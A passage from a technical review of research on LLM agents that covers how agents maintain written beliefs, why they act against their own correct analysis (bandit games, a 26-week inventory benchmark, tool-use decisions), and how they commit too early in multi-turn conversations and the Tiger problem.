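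*NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) uses simulation only when quick decisions fail. Its agent stores what it knows as a network of short facts, such as which object is in which container. The agent quickly chooses an action, and a checking step evaluates whether that action serves the goal. After repeated rejections, for example three in a row, the agent plans by simulating several possible futures.

### Training a model to write its own belief

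In most real tasks nobody can write the belief program by hand, so the model has to maintain the belief itself. ABBEL, Lidayan and colleagues' two-call agent, replaces the history with a written belief, but untrained models often lost information when they wrote it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

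Rewarding only the final result gives the model little guidance about which sentence in which belief caused a failure. The researchers therefore added a separate reward for the belief, which they call belief grading. They tested it in a three-character, code-breaking version of Wordle. A program worked out which characters were still possible in each position, and the model earned the reward only if its belief matched the program's answer.

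They also tried it on a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user before writing a short function. No program could compute the right belief for such a conversation, so they graded each new belief by how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest answer from the old belief, the question and the new belief. A belief that omits the answer gets a low grade because it makes the answer hard to reconstruct.

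| What the trained model relied on | Wrong guesses in the code game (lower is better) | Hidden tests passed in programming | Peak memory in programming, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 51.9% | 1,408 |
| Written belief, rewarded for results only | 10.8 | 45.5% | 420 |
| Written belief, with belief grading | 9.0 | 47.9% | 601 |

In the code game, belief grading removed the disadvantage of discarding the history. The graded agent's small lead over the full-history agent could be chance, since each figure averages only three training runs, and a larger 14-billion-parameter model only tied at 8.3. In programming, the graded agent recovered a little over a third of the performance lost by discarding the history and still used less than half the memory.

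Another comparison in the code game tests more directly whether a separate analysis improves decisions. One agent wrote a belief at every step and kept the full history, while the other had only the history. The agent that wrote beliefs did better early in training, but once this model had learned the game, writing them no longer improved its guesses. Beliefs still saved memory when they replaced the history.

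Separating the belief from the reasoning did help in a longer task, where the agent searched a database to answer up to 16 questions. An earlier system, MEM1, keeps all its reasoning as memory, so penalising long memories would also discourage reasoning. Lidayan and colleagues could penalise long beliefs without penalising the reasoning. With 16 questions, their agent scored 40% higher than MEM1 with a third less memory. It also roughly matched an agent with the full history while using a thirteenth of the memory, even though it was trained on tasks with only two questions.

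### A record of progress

PABU, built by Jiang and colleagues, replaces the history with a short record of progress, recent attempts and saved observations. In a single call, one model decides whether to save the latest observation, writes out the current progress and then chooses an action, so PABU is not a strict two-stage agent.

The researchers trained the model to imitate successful runs. They used a language model to mark the essential actions in each run, describe the progress each one made and identify the observations that later steps would need. Where the original agent took a nonessential action, they replaced it with the next essential one. The model therefore learned to act better than the original agent and to keep a shorter record.

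Across eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for ATLAS, the best earlier agent trained on the same collection of runs. A test on ALFWorld with a 1-billion-parameter model shows that most of a gain like this may come from something other than the record.

| Training actions | What the agent carries forward | Tasks completed | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original actions | Full history | 48.5% | 1,672,162 |
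| Essential actions only | Full history | 80.5% | 1,389,159 |
| Wasted actions replaced | Full history | 84.5% | 1,015,571 |
| Wasted actions replaced | PABU's record | 90.0% | 502,426 |

Better training actions account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained. Replacing the history added the other 5.5 points and halved the text the model read, although the model wrote about 70% more. PABU did worse than ATLAS on two tool-use tasks, scoring 35% against 60% on weather queries and 75% against 90% on film queries.

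The task determines which parts of the history an agent can safely drop. When Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the record, agents in ALFWorld needed little from earlier observations but did need the list of actions they had already tried. In Wordle, agents needed both the earlier guesses and the feedback on them, because a player has to combine clues from several turns.

### Keeping doubt in the record

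A note that the agent has "found the kitchen" doesn't include a probability, and ABBEL's prose beliefs need not include one either. Kumar and colleagues describe BeliefMem, a 2026 memory system by Liao and colleagues that stores several candidate conclusions with a probability for each. This lets the agent keep competing interpretations of the same evidence until new evidence changes their probabilities.

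Agent-BRACE, by Singh and colleagues, attaches one of seven verbal certainty labels to each claim in the agent's belief. For instance, the belief might state that the agent is confirmed to be in the kitchen and that the east exit almost certainly leads to the hallway. The prompt requires claims about the agent's location, the exits, the relevant objects, its inventory and its progress, and forbids plans.

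The researchers first trained the analysis model to imitate beliefs written by GPT-5.4 mini, then trained both models by reinforcement learning. The decision model earned a reward only for completing the task. The analysis model's reward also depended on whether the model made correct claims, incorporated new observations, and used the full range of labels. A larger language model checked the claims against the true state of the game.

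Training used only one kind of text adventure, Quest. The tests added a treasure hunt and a cooking game, and the figures below are average success rates over all three.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained to act directly on the history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Agent-BRACE with the analysis model kept fixed | 51.3% | 56.7% |
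| Fixed analysis model writing a plain summary | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The last two rows suggest that using labelled claims instead of a plain summary adds about 12 points. Training the analysis model alongside the decision model adds more, about 22 points. Finer labels also help, especially for Qwen3-4B, which lost 14 points when it could no longer distinguish "probable" from "unlikely".

Agent-BRACE's gain over acting directly is harder to attribute to the split, because the system also had a second model, examples from a stronger teacher and a judge with access to the hidden state. Without the teacher's examples and the game-specific parts of the prompt, the Qwen3-4B version scored 69.3%, below the simpler agent's 74.0%. Even the complete system scored lower than that agent on cooking (69.0% versus 75.5%). On ALFWorld it scored higher (30.7% versus 27.9%) but took about twice as many steps.

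Its labels were also poorly calibrated if read as probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted each label to a number and measured the average squared error, on which a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The error fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game, so it remained worse than always answering 50%, although they write that it stayed below 0.25. Part of the error comes from the conversion, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero even though more than half of the claims with that label were true. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time. A decision model trained on these labels can learn how often claims with each label are true, which may be one reason training the two models together helped so much.

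More accurate beliefs did not always produce better decisions. When the researchers stopped rewarding the analysis model for correct and up-to-date claims, the average success rate with Qwen3-4B fell from 79.3% to 75.3%, but the rate on cooking rose from 69.0% to 82.0%, well above that of the agent that acted directly.

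## Why do agents with a correct analysis still choose badly?

An agent that has understood its situation still has to weigh the drawbacks of each action, plan for what comes next and sometimes break a habit. Language models often fail at these steps. In a 2026 test, four models detected most of the hidden problems in a supply chain, usually within a week, but two of them still did worse on average than a simple rule that used none of the warning signs. Using ordinary code for the decision stage can correct some of these failures. Asking a model to state its judgement before acting on it is less reliable, because the model may follow a poor judgement more closely.

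### Buttons the model never presses

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the knowing-doing gap with a gambling game. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each of which pays random amounts around its own fixed average. A player who keeps pressing the best button so far may miss an untried one that pays more.

A standard solution is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, which gives each button a score:

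$$\text{score} = \text{average payout so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here $t$ is the total number of presses so far, and $n$ is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. An untried button has an infinite score, so a player following the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

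The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even when the arithmetic was slightly off. By this standard, 87% of the rationales were correct. After a correct rationale, however, the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, meaning the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%.)

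Under these definitions, the greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button remains untried, so the gap is mostly a failure to try new buttons. In an example from Schmied and colleagues, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and nothing else. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and added, "We'll explore these later". It then named green as the button with the highest score and pressed it. The action matched the model's written conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted the scores it had just written. "Knowing" in this experiment therefore means having the right numbers, even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

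When the researchers made Gemma 2 27B press every button once at the start, it came close to UCB's results. Once it had some information about each button, it chose between them fairly well.

When one button appeared many times in the history, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose it up to 96% of the time, even when another button had given higher rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time.

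Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. The models wrote their own reasoning, and the training rewarded whatever led to higher payouts. Both models played better afterward. The smaller one tried 12% more of the buttons, and when the history contained only a few repetitions, its copying fell from 70% to 35% of choices. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they compared rationales with actions only in the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, so a narrower gap is just one likely explanation for the improvement.

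### Managing stock for 26 weeks

The gambling game has a known right answer at every step, which most real decisions lack. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a longer and more realistic test in which an agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Customers normally want about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. The agent loses $20 for each unit a customer wants but cannot buy, and pays $1 a week for each unit in storage or in transit.

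Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the main supplier's reliability, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each switches between normal and stressed conditions regardless of what the agent does. The agent sees only indirect signs of these conditions, such as waiting times at the port and counts of passing ships. It must write a rationale with each week's order, so every run produces 26 stated beliefs.

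Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's total cost with the costs of two conventional programs. The first is a simple rule that uses no symptoms and each week orders enough to bring the stock, including units on the way, up to about 93. The second is a reference policy that runs a Bayes filter for each factor, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short list. This policy has the same information as the agent. In an earlier benchmark, the reference program had access to hidden facts, so an agent's shortfall might have come from missing information rather than poor choices.

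The agent's skill score places its cost between the two:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was therefore

$$\frac{9101 - 8539}{9101 - 6932} = 0.26$$

The model achieved about a quarter of the saving available from reading the symptoms well. A score below zero means the agent spent more than it would have by following the simple rule.

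The researchers ran four models through 50 scenarios each and finished in July 2026. A smaller language model read each rationale and listed the factors the agent described as current problems.

| Model | Disruptions detected | Average delay in weeks | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
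| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected disruptions about equally well, but their costs differed widely. The two models that detected disruptions fastest had the lowest skill. DeepSeek's average score makes its typical runs look worse than they were, because a few very expensive runs pulled it down. Its median score was 0.15, slightly better than the simple rule.

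### Too little and too much

Claude Sonnet 5 responded too weakly in the scenario from the worked example. In week 16 it noticed that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. The port stayed congested from week 17 to week 24, while demand rose. By week 22 the agent had no stock, but it counted 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the same congestion, and wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy placed modest orders throughout.

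A sea order placed in week 22 would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, so it could not have prevented those four bad weeks. Only earlier orders or air freight could have helped. The agent's reasoning sounds prudent in any one week, but the problem comes from the cumulative effect of its weekly decisions.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, overreacted when the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure correctly, fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered another 80 by sea. It already had 117 units on the way, so the total came to nearly ten weeks of normal demand. The agent noticed promptly when the canal reopened, but it had already committed the money. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

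Deb and Krishnan suspect that overspending also explains the poor averages of DeepSeek and Grok. In weeks when these two models had correctly named a problem, they ran out of stock no more often than the others but had the highest total costs. Deb and Krishnan base this explanation on reading the agents' records and did not break down the two models' costs to confirm it.

In each of the nine scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule, its spending on air freight alone exceeded the whole difference between them. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was mostly reacting to real problems but paying too much to deal with them.

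GPT-5.4 used its protective options much less. In 63% of the scenarios with quality problems, it never paid $40 to inspect a batch. Deb and Krishnan treat this as under-response, but at the prices they set, skipping the inspection seems to have often been sensible, even after a correct diagnosis. At worst, about 6% of units are defective, and an inspection recovers about 70% of those, which is less than one unit on average in a batch of 20. Recovering a unit avoids a $15 repair charge and at most a $20 missed sale, so an inspection would save at most about $29, less than the $40 it costs.

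### Is the shortfall really a failure to act?

The researchers also measured how often shelves ran empty in weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem. In scenarios with long disruptions, this happened in 34% to 43% of such weeks, depending on the model. They warn against reading the figure as a measure of inaction. For every model, correctly diagnosed weeks ended in shortages more often than undiagnosed ones (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5, for example). Severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to cause shortages. A shortage may also result from an order the agent failed to place weeks earlier.

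Each model played each scenario only once, so individual scores could change on a second attempt. The large differences between the models' averages are more trustworthy.

A more basic difficulty is that the reference policy uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, such as the usual 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, while the models received only a description in words. Some of the gap between a model and the reference may therefore arise because the model lacks information about how long problems last. The comparison with the simple rule is safer, because that rule uses only the usual level and variability of demand, the delivery time and the costs.

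Detection is also a lenient test of what an agent believes. An agent gets credit for writing that the port is congested whether it expects the congestion to last one week or eight, but the right order depends on the duration. The detection score also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that saw disruptions everywhere would detect real ones quickly and might also overspend. DeepSeek and Grok detect disruptions quickly and overspend, but the published results don't include a false-alarm rate that could test this explanation.

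*STOCKTAKE* shows that agents can notice problems and still manage them badly. It provides weaker evidence that the models' beliefs were good enough and only their actions were at fault.

### Knowing when to use a tool

Deciding whether to use a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, is a simpler case of the same problem. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, then separately let it carry out the task and recorded which tools it used. They measured the gap between judgement and action as the percentage of tasks a model judged correctly but handled wrongly, minus the percentage it judged wrongly but handled correctly.

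On tasks that always needed a tool, the standard version of Qwen3-235B had a gap of 42.58 points, while the reasoning version had a gap of 1.96. This fits *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, which found that reasoning brought a model's actions closer to its decoded beliefs without making those beliefs sharper. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a small gap, since DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points on the same tasks.

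On tasks that needed no tool, reasoning could even widen the gap. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising such tasks but called tools more often, and its gap grew from 8.55 to 33.67 points. On 45% of these tasks, GPT-5.5 judged correctly but then used the wrong tools, usually by calling one it didn't need.

Unnecessary tool calls may not be serious errors, though. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning rarely avoided calling them, yet it completed 96% of the tasks successfully. GPT-5 avoided them much more often and completed 61%. If a call uses few resources, checking an answer that is probably right can be a good decision.

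In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap inside four small open models, using arithmetic problems and factual questions. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it answered wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. When the models could choose whether to use a calculator or search engine, their choices disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions.

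The researchers trained one probe to read from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. In the two models they traced question by question, most errors occurred when the first probe was right and the model did the opposite, often even when the probe was very confident. Each probe uses a direction in the activations, and in the last layers, just before the model begins its answer, the two directions were almost unrelated. The same was true of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B.

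This result suggests that the model did not use information available to it, but it doesn't prove that the model held a belief. On arithmetic, a probe can do well by detecting long numbers or many steps, which make a problem look hard. Cheng and colleagues note that need was easier to decode on arithmetic than on factual questions, where difficulty is less visible. Belief and action are also sometimes linked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's internal confidence influences whether it answers a question or declines.

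### Poor arithmetic about costs

Some agents estimate a probability correctly but fail to work out which action it supports. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong answer, so that answering was worthwhile only at higher and higher confidence. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so they should have answered less often, but they kept answering. On the hardest questions, they lost points overall.

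An agent can also make a mistake partway through a written calculation. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a poker agent estimated its chance of winning, restated a rule for choosing and then applied it. Of the agent's errors, 38% involved a poor estimate and 33% came from misapplying the correct rule to reasonable numbers. The rest were close calls. In a similar test with a DeepSeek reasoning model, the final action contradicted the stated conclusion in only 1.4% of decisions. An agent can reach the wrong conclusion and then act on it, as Gemma did with the untried buttons.

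A second stage written in code can largely fix this fault. The best responses that Sobotka and colleagues calculated in their matrix games are one example. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) had a language model gather the details of an inventory problem in conversation and pass them to an optimisation program. Costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, handled the whole problem. Giving GPT-4o perfect information did not improve its decisions, so better analysis alone would not have helped it.

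However, letting the model make the final decision can work better than leaving it to code. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared two ways of combining a language model with a standard ordering formula. In one, the model estimated demand and the formula placed the order. In the other, the formula recommended an order and the model could override it. Both did better than the model or the formula alone, and the second did best, scoring 0.538 compared with 0.494 for the model alone. The model may use information that the formula leaves out, such as an approaching holiday.

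If nobody has a suitable formula, the model can sometimes write one. In the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, Plaat and colleagues describe models that produce a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they follow it themselves. Running the algorithm as ordinary code avoids these mistakes.

### No plan, or a vague belief

Arithmetic about a single decision would not have kept Claude Sonnet 5 from running out of stock, because each order affected stock several weeks later. A decision stage could help if it simulated the coming weeks, as the reference policy in *STOCKTAKE* does. Deb and Krishnan did not test that policy with a language model's beliefs. Such a test would show directly how much of the models' shortfall comes from poor planning and how much from their beliefs.

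In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models to write a plan before acting. Their agents answer questions about scientific papers, and untrained versions often repeat the same useless search. The plan mainly helped the agents stop doing this. Training on examples with plans, followed by reinforcement learning, cut tool calls by 31% compared with ordinary training on examples. Accuracy rose only slightly. With the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, it went from 23.9% to 25.3% on one set of questions and from 45.6% to 48.3% on another.

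Wang and colleagues also gave their agent a three-button version of the gambling game. After correct reasoning, the trained model pressed the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original Qwen2.5-7B. This improvement is encouraging but covers only a small share of decisions, because the trained model reasoned correctly in only 16.5% of steps and the original in 13.7%. Random guessing would find the best of three buttons a third of the time, so the models probably often failed to calculate usable scores at all.

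A correct belief can also be too vague to act on. Knowing that "the port is congested" does not tell a planner how much stock to order. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in cancer cases where guidelines allowed two or three treatments and nothing clearly favoured one. Models listed an acceptable treatment in their reasoning, then asked for more information instead of choosing it. Models that committed more readily had a smaller gap between reasoning and choice (only 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), but often because they chose a wrong treatment.

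A better decision stage cannot supply information that the analysis left out, such as the van seller's deadline or how long the congestion will last. The decision stage also needs a rule for choosing among several actions that are about equally good.

### Making the model follow its own judgement

Habits are harder to fix by asking for a better analysis, because the agent may already have the right information. Code can override a habit, as it did when Schmied and colleagues forced the agent to try every button. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' program forced a tool call when their probe indicated that the model needed one, and blocked the call when it didn't.

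| Model and task | Wrong tool decisions before | After the probe took control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% |

These results come from questions that were not used to train the probe. The method requires access to the model's activations and a large set of questions to measure what the model can do unaided, so it best suits open models and repetitive tasks.

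Cheng and colleagues also tried an ordinary two-stage prompt, in which the model first said yes or no to needing a tool and then answered the question. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B contradicted its judgement only 2% of the time, but the judgements were poor, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need the search engine for any factual question, and it never searched. The two-stage prompt had removed the visible gap between the model's judgement and its actions, but by the researchers' standard, the judgement was wrong for 28% of those questions.

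Training might improve analysis and choice together. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to act on their beliefs, which a program can check. Yamin and colleagues' gate, which learned to spot missing costs before a second model chose, suggests that agents could also be trained to recognise when a correct probability is not enough to decide.

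## What goes wrong when the signals are ambiguous?

Language models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous signal before they have enough evidence, and their early guesses then interfere with their later reasoning. A separate analysis stage can prevent some of this if it passes on the remaining uncertainty and omits discarded guesses. In the most direct test of this idea, which used the Tiger problem, an agent that received exact probabilities did better, but the test was small and did not compare agents under equivalent conditions.

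### Settling on one reading too early

Suppose a user asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" but doesn't say until later messages how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many Jay needs or how quickly they melt. A model that answers straight away has to make up those facts. The made-up facts stay in the conversation, and the model rereads them alongside the real ones before every later reply.

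*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 600 requests from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. When a simulated user revealed each request one piece at a time, the models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole request at once. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so splitting the requests had not removed anything important.

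On programming and arithmetic, models averaged 31 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Waiting may not explain the whole difference, since models may answer sooner on some problems than on others. However, even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete request, which suggests that the models kept patching their first attempt instead of starting again.

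The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much performance as the others, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (July 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found a similar fault. Models went ahead with tasks before the user had met the stated preconditions, and extended reasoning helped only a little.

Laban and Hayashi also tried reminding two OpenAI models of what the user had said.

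| How the model received the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message listing them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the same pieces as in the second row, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts. This is a good argument for a two-stage agent in which the first call writes a clean statement of what the user wants and a fresh call works from that statement alone. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that rewriting the input to make the user's intent explicit recovered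 a substantial part of the lost performance. It also points out that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, whereas many real users would.

Newer models still have the problem, though no longer in every case. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from the earlier study. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the whole task was given in one message to 55.4% when it was spread over several.

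| Model | Programming | Arithmetic | Tool calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 87% → 41% | 94% → 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 95% → 51% | 94% → 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 94% → 38% | 93% → 36% |

The researchers suggest that progress in conversational coding may explain why programming holds up so well. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, each got exactly 45 of the 107 database queries right, which points to a habit that many models share. Further training raised Gemma's score from 42% to 64%, so the habit can be changed.

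Training can also teach a model to wait. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models to hold back during the early messages, then answer at the end as they would have answered the complete request. It describes this kind of failure as "largely closeable". A builder could instead add a check for whether the user has said enough, and test it on the 1,661 points in conversations that *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels by whether the user has supplied enough to answer.

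### Acting when more information was worth buying

Some agents commit too early even when checking again would carry only a small penalty. In the Tiger problem, after one 85% accurate cue, opening the door that cue favours loses 6.5 points on average, while listening again loses 1 point. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead should therefore listen. If it keeps listening until one side leads by two cues, it will listen about 1.7 more times on average and can expect to gain about 5 points, net of those listens.

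Chattopadhayay and Halder tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would do this in their September 2026 evaluation of the Belief-State Engine. Each episode began with a free cue and ended when the agent opened a door. One version of the agent saw only the latest cue. A second also wrote a belief in prose and carried it forward. A third saw the exact probabilities the engine had calculated from the cues instead of the cues themselves. All three played the same 40 episodes.

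| What GPT-4o received | Correct doors | Average return, with 95% interval | Listens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest cue | 32 of 40 (80%) | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | 0 |
| Its own prose belief and the latest cue | 32 of 40 (80%) | −12.0 (−25.8 to 1.8) | 0 |
| Exact probabilities | 38 of 40 (95%) | +3.1 (−4.4 to 8.2) | 1.45 |

The agent with exact probabilities did better because it listened. It averaged 1.45 listens in addition to the free cue, close to the 1.7 that the lead-by-two rule requires, and its success rate was close to the 97% that the rule would achieve. In this run, GPT-4o made good use of the exact probabilities.

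The comparison with the prose belief is much less informative. The agent that kept its belief in prose opened a door immediately in every episode, so it never had to combine a second cue with its existing belief, and its ability to update was almost untested. The reported accuracy of the prose beliefs is also uninformative, because the scoring program recorded every one as exactly 50–50, which is the value it assigns to a belief it can't parse.

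Differences between the prompts could also explain the result. The prose agent was asked for a one-line belief followed by an action, and it used 249 tokens per decision. The agent with exact probabilities used about 520, which suggests that it wrote out more reasoning. More importantly, the two weaker agents were told the payoffs and which side the sound came from, but not that the sound was right 85% of the time. The agent with exact probabilities did in effect receive this information, because its first prompt gave an 85% probability that the tiger was on one side. Its advantage may therefore come from knowing how reliable the sound was, not from having a program track the belief. Telling all three agents the accuracy would have made the comparison much fairer.

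Luck matters a good deal in a test this small. All three intervals for the average return include zero, although the paper's text says the interval for exact probabilities does not. The two weaker agents were also unlucky, because the free cue was wrong in eight of the 40 episodes, where six would be typical. This lowered their average return from an expected −6.5 to −12.

When the researchers reran the agent with exact probabilities on the first 25 of the same episodes, it chose correctly in only 21, or 84%. An agent that always waited for a two-cue lead would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The agent must have sometimes broken this rule, because after one free cue, reaching a lead of two always takes an odd number of listens, and 25 odd numbers cannot add up to the 32 listens in this run. A version of the engine without the prediction step scored 92%. That step changes nothing in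 Tiger while the doors stay shut, so effectively the same agent scored 95%, 84% and 92% in three runs.

Removing the correction step gave a clearer result. The engine then reported 50–50 no matter how many cues arrived, and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes. This shows that the probabilities in the prompt affected its choices.

The larger task was a simulated attack on six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which makes 64 possible states. The agent could scan a computer for a small penalty or try to break into it. The prose agent had the highest average return at +7.9, compared with −2.8 for the agent given exact probabilities and −5.4 for the agent given only the latest scan, but the intervals overlap so heavily that the order could be due to chance. The engine's probabilities were also exact only for its model of the task, which left out one of the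 best signals available. The model treated the outcome of a break-in attempt as uninformative, so a failed attempt did not lower the probability that the computer was vulnerable. Only 14% of break-in attempts by the agent given these probabilities succeeded.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's abstract describes six comparison agents, ten variations and a repeat with an open model. They state in the results section that they could afford to run only two of the agents and three of the variations, and did not run the repeat. The missing runs include an agent that reasons step by step and one that keeps the full history, the alternatives most builders would consider. They also include a version that passes on only the most likely state, which would have measured how much the rest of the belief helps a language model.

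Developers can apply the remedy before those results are available. Before any action that the agent can't undo, code can compare the expected payoff of acting now with that of asking one more question, as the system in *Value of Information* does. The comparison requires a figure for how reliable the answer will be, which two of the three Tiger agents lacked.

### Counting one signal twice, or a guess as a fact

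A careful analysis can still cause harm if the decision stage counts its evidence twice. Suppose the analysis stage receives a cue that the tiger is on the left and writes "85% left". The decision stage receives both this note and the original cue, treats the cue as new evidence and updates again. Its belief rises to 97%, as if there had been two separate cues, and it opens the right-hand door when it should have listened again. The tiger will be behind that door 15% of the time, rather than the 3% implied by the inflated belief.

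The same thing can happen whenever an agent receives a summary along with the record behind it, or treats its own earlier conclusion as independent evidence. The note should therefore include what it is based on, for example "85% left, based on the cue at step 1", so that the decision stage can add only the cues that arrived later. Having a program track the belief is more reliable, because the program can mark each signal as used.

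A related mistake is for the decision stage to ignore uncertainty stated in the analysis. If the analysis stage outputs "probably left, but this is only one cue" and the decision stage plans as if the tiger were definitely on the left, it has reduced a tentative judgement to a point estimate.

Chen and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which models confuse ideas mentioned in a conversation with ideas that still apply. In one example, a user buying four bags of something suggests buying two instead, then rejects the suggestion. The price should stay at $300, but a model may answer $150. With the task spread over several messages, a rejected suggestion lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%. Two messages of harmless clarification instead lowered it to 51.0%, so about half of the drop came from the extra messages. When models got a task right without the suggestion but wrong with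 it, 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected idea. Repetition increased the drop. In four models, accuracy fell by an average of 21 points after four rejected suggestions, compared with 8 points after four rounds of clarification.

These experiments concern a user's wishes, not a hidden state, but they suggest a risk for written analyses. A thorough analyst lists explanations that the evidence has ruled out, and a decision stage with this weakness might act on one of them. It is probably safer to give the decision stage only the explanations that remain possible, with their probabilities, and to keep the others in a log for people to inspect.

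Chen and colleagues also trained each model, given the whole conversation, to match the answers of a frozen copy given the task in its final form. This raised average accuracy across four open models from 40.3% to 51.1%. On examples where users had rejected a suggestion, the method did no better than ordinary training (38.6% against 39.1%), though both did better than the original models (31.5%).

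### Misjudging later evidence

An agent that keeps track of its uncertainty must still update its beliefs by the right amount. In the Tiger problem, each cue should multiply the odds in favour of its side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Suppose an agent gives its first cue full weight and each later cue half weight (the square root of that factor). If it first hears "left" and then only "right", it needs five "right" cues before opening the left-hand door looks worthwhile, while an agent that updates correctly needs three.

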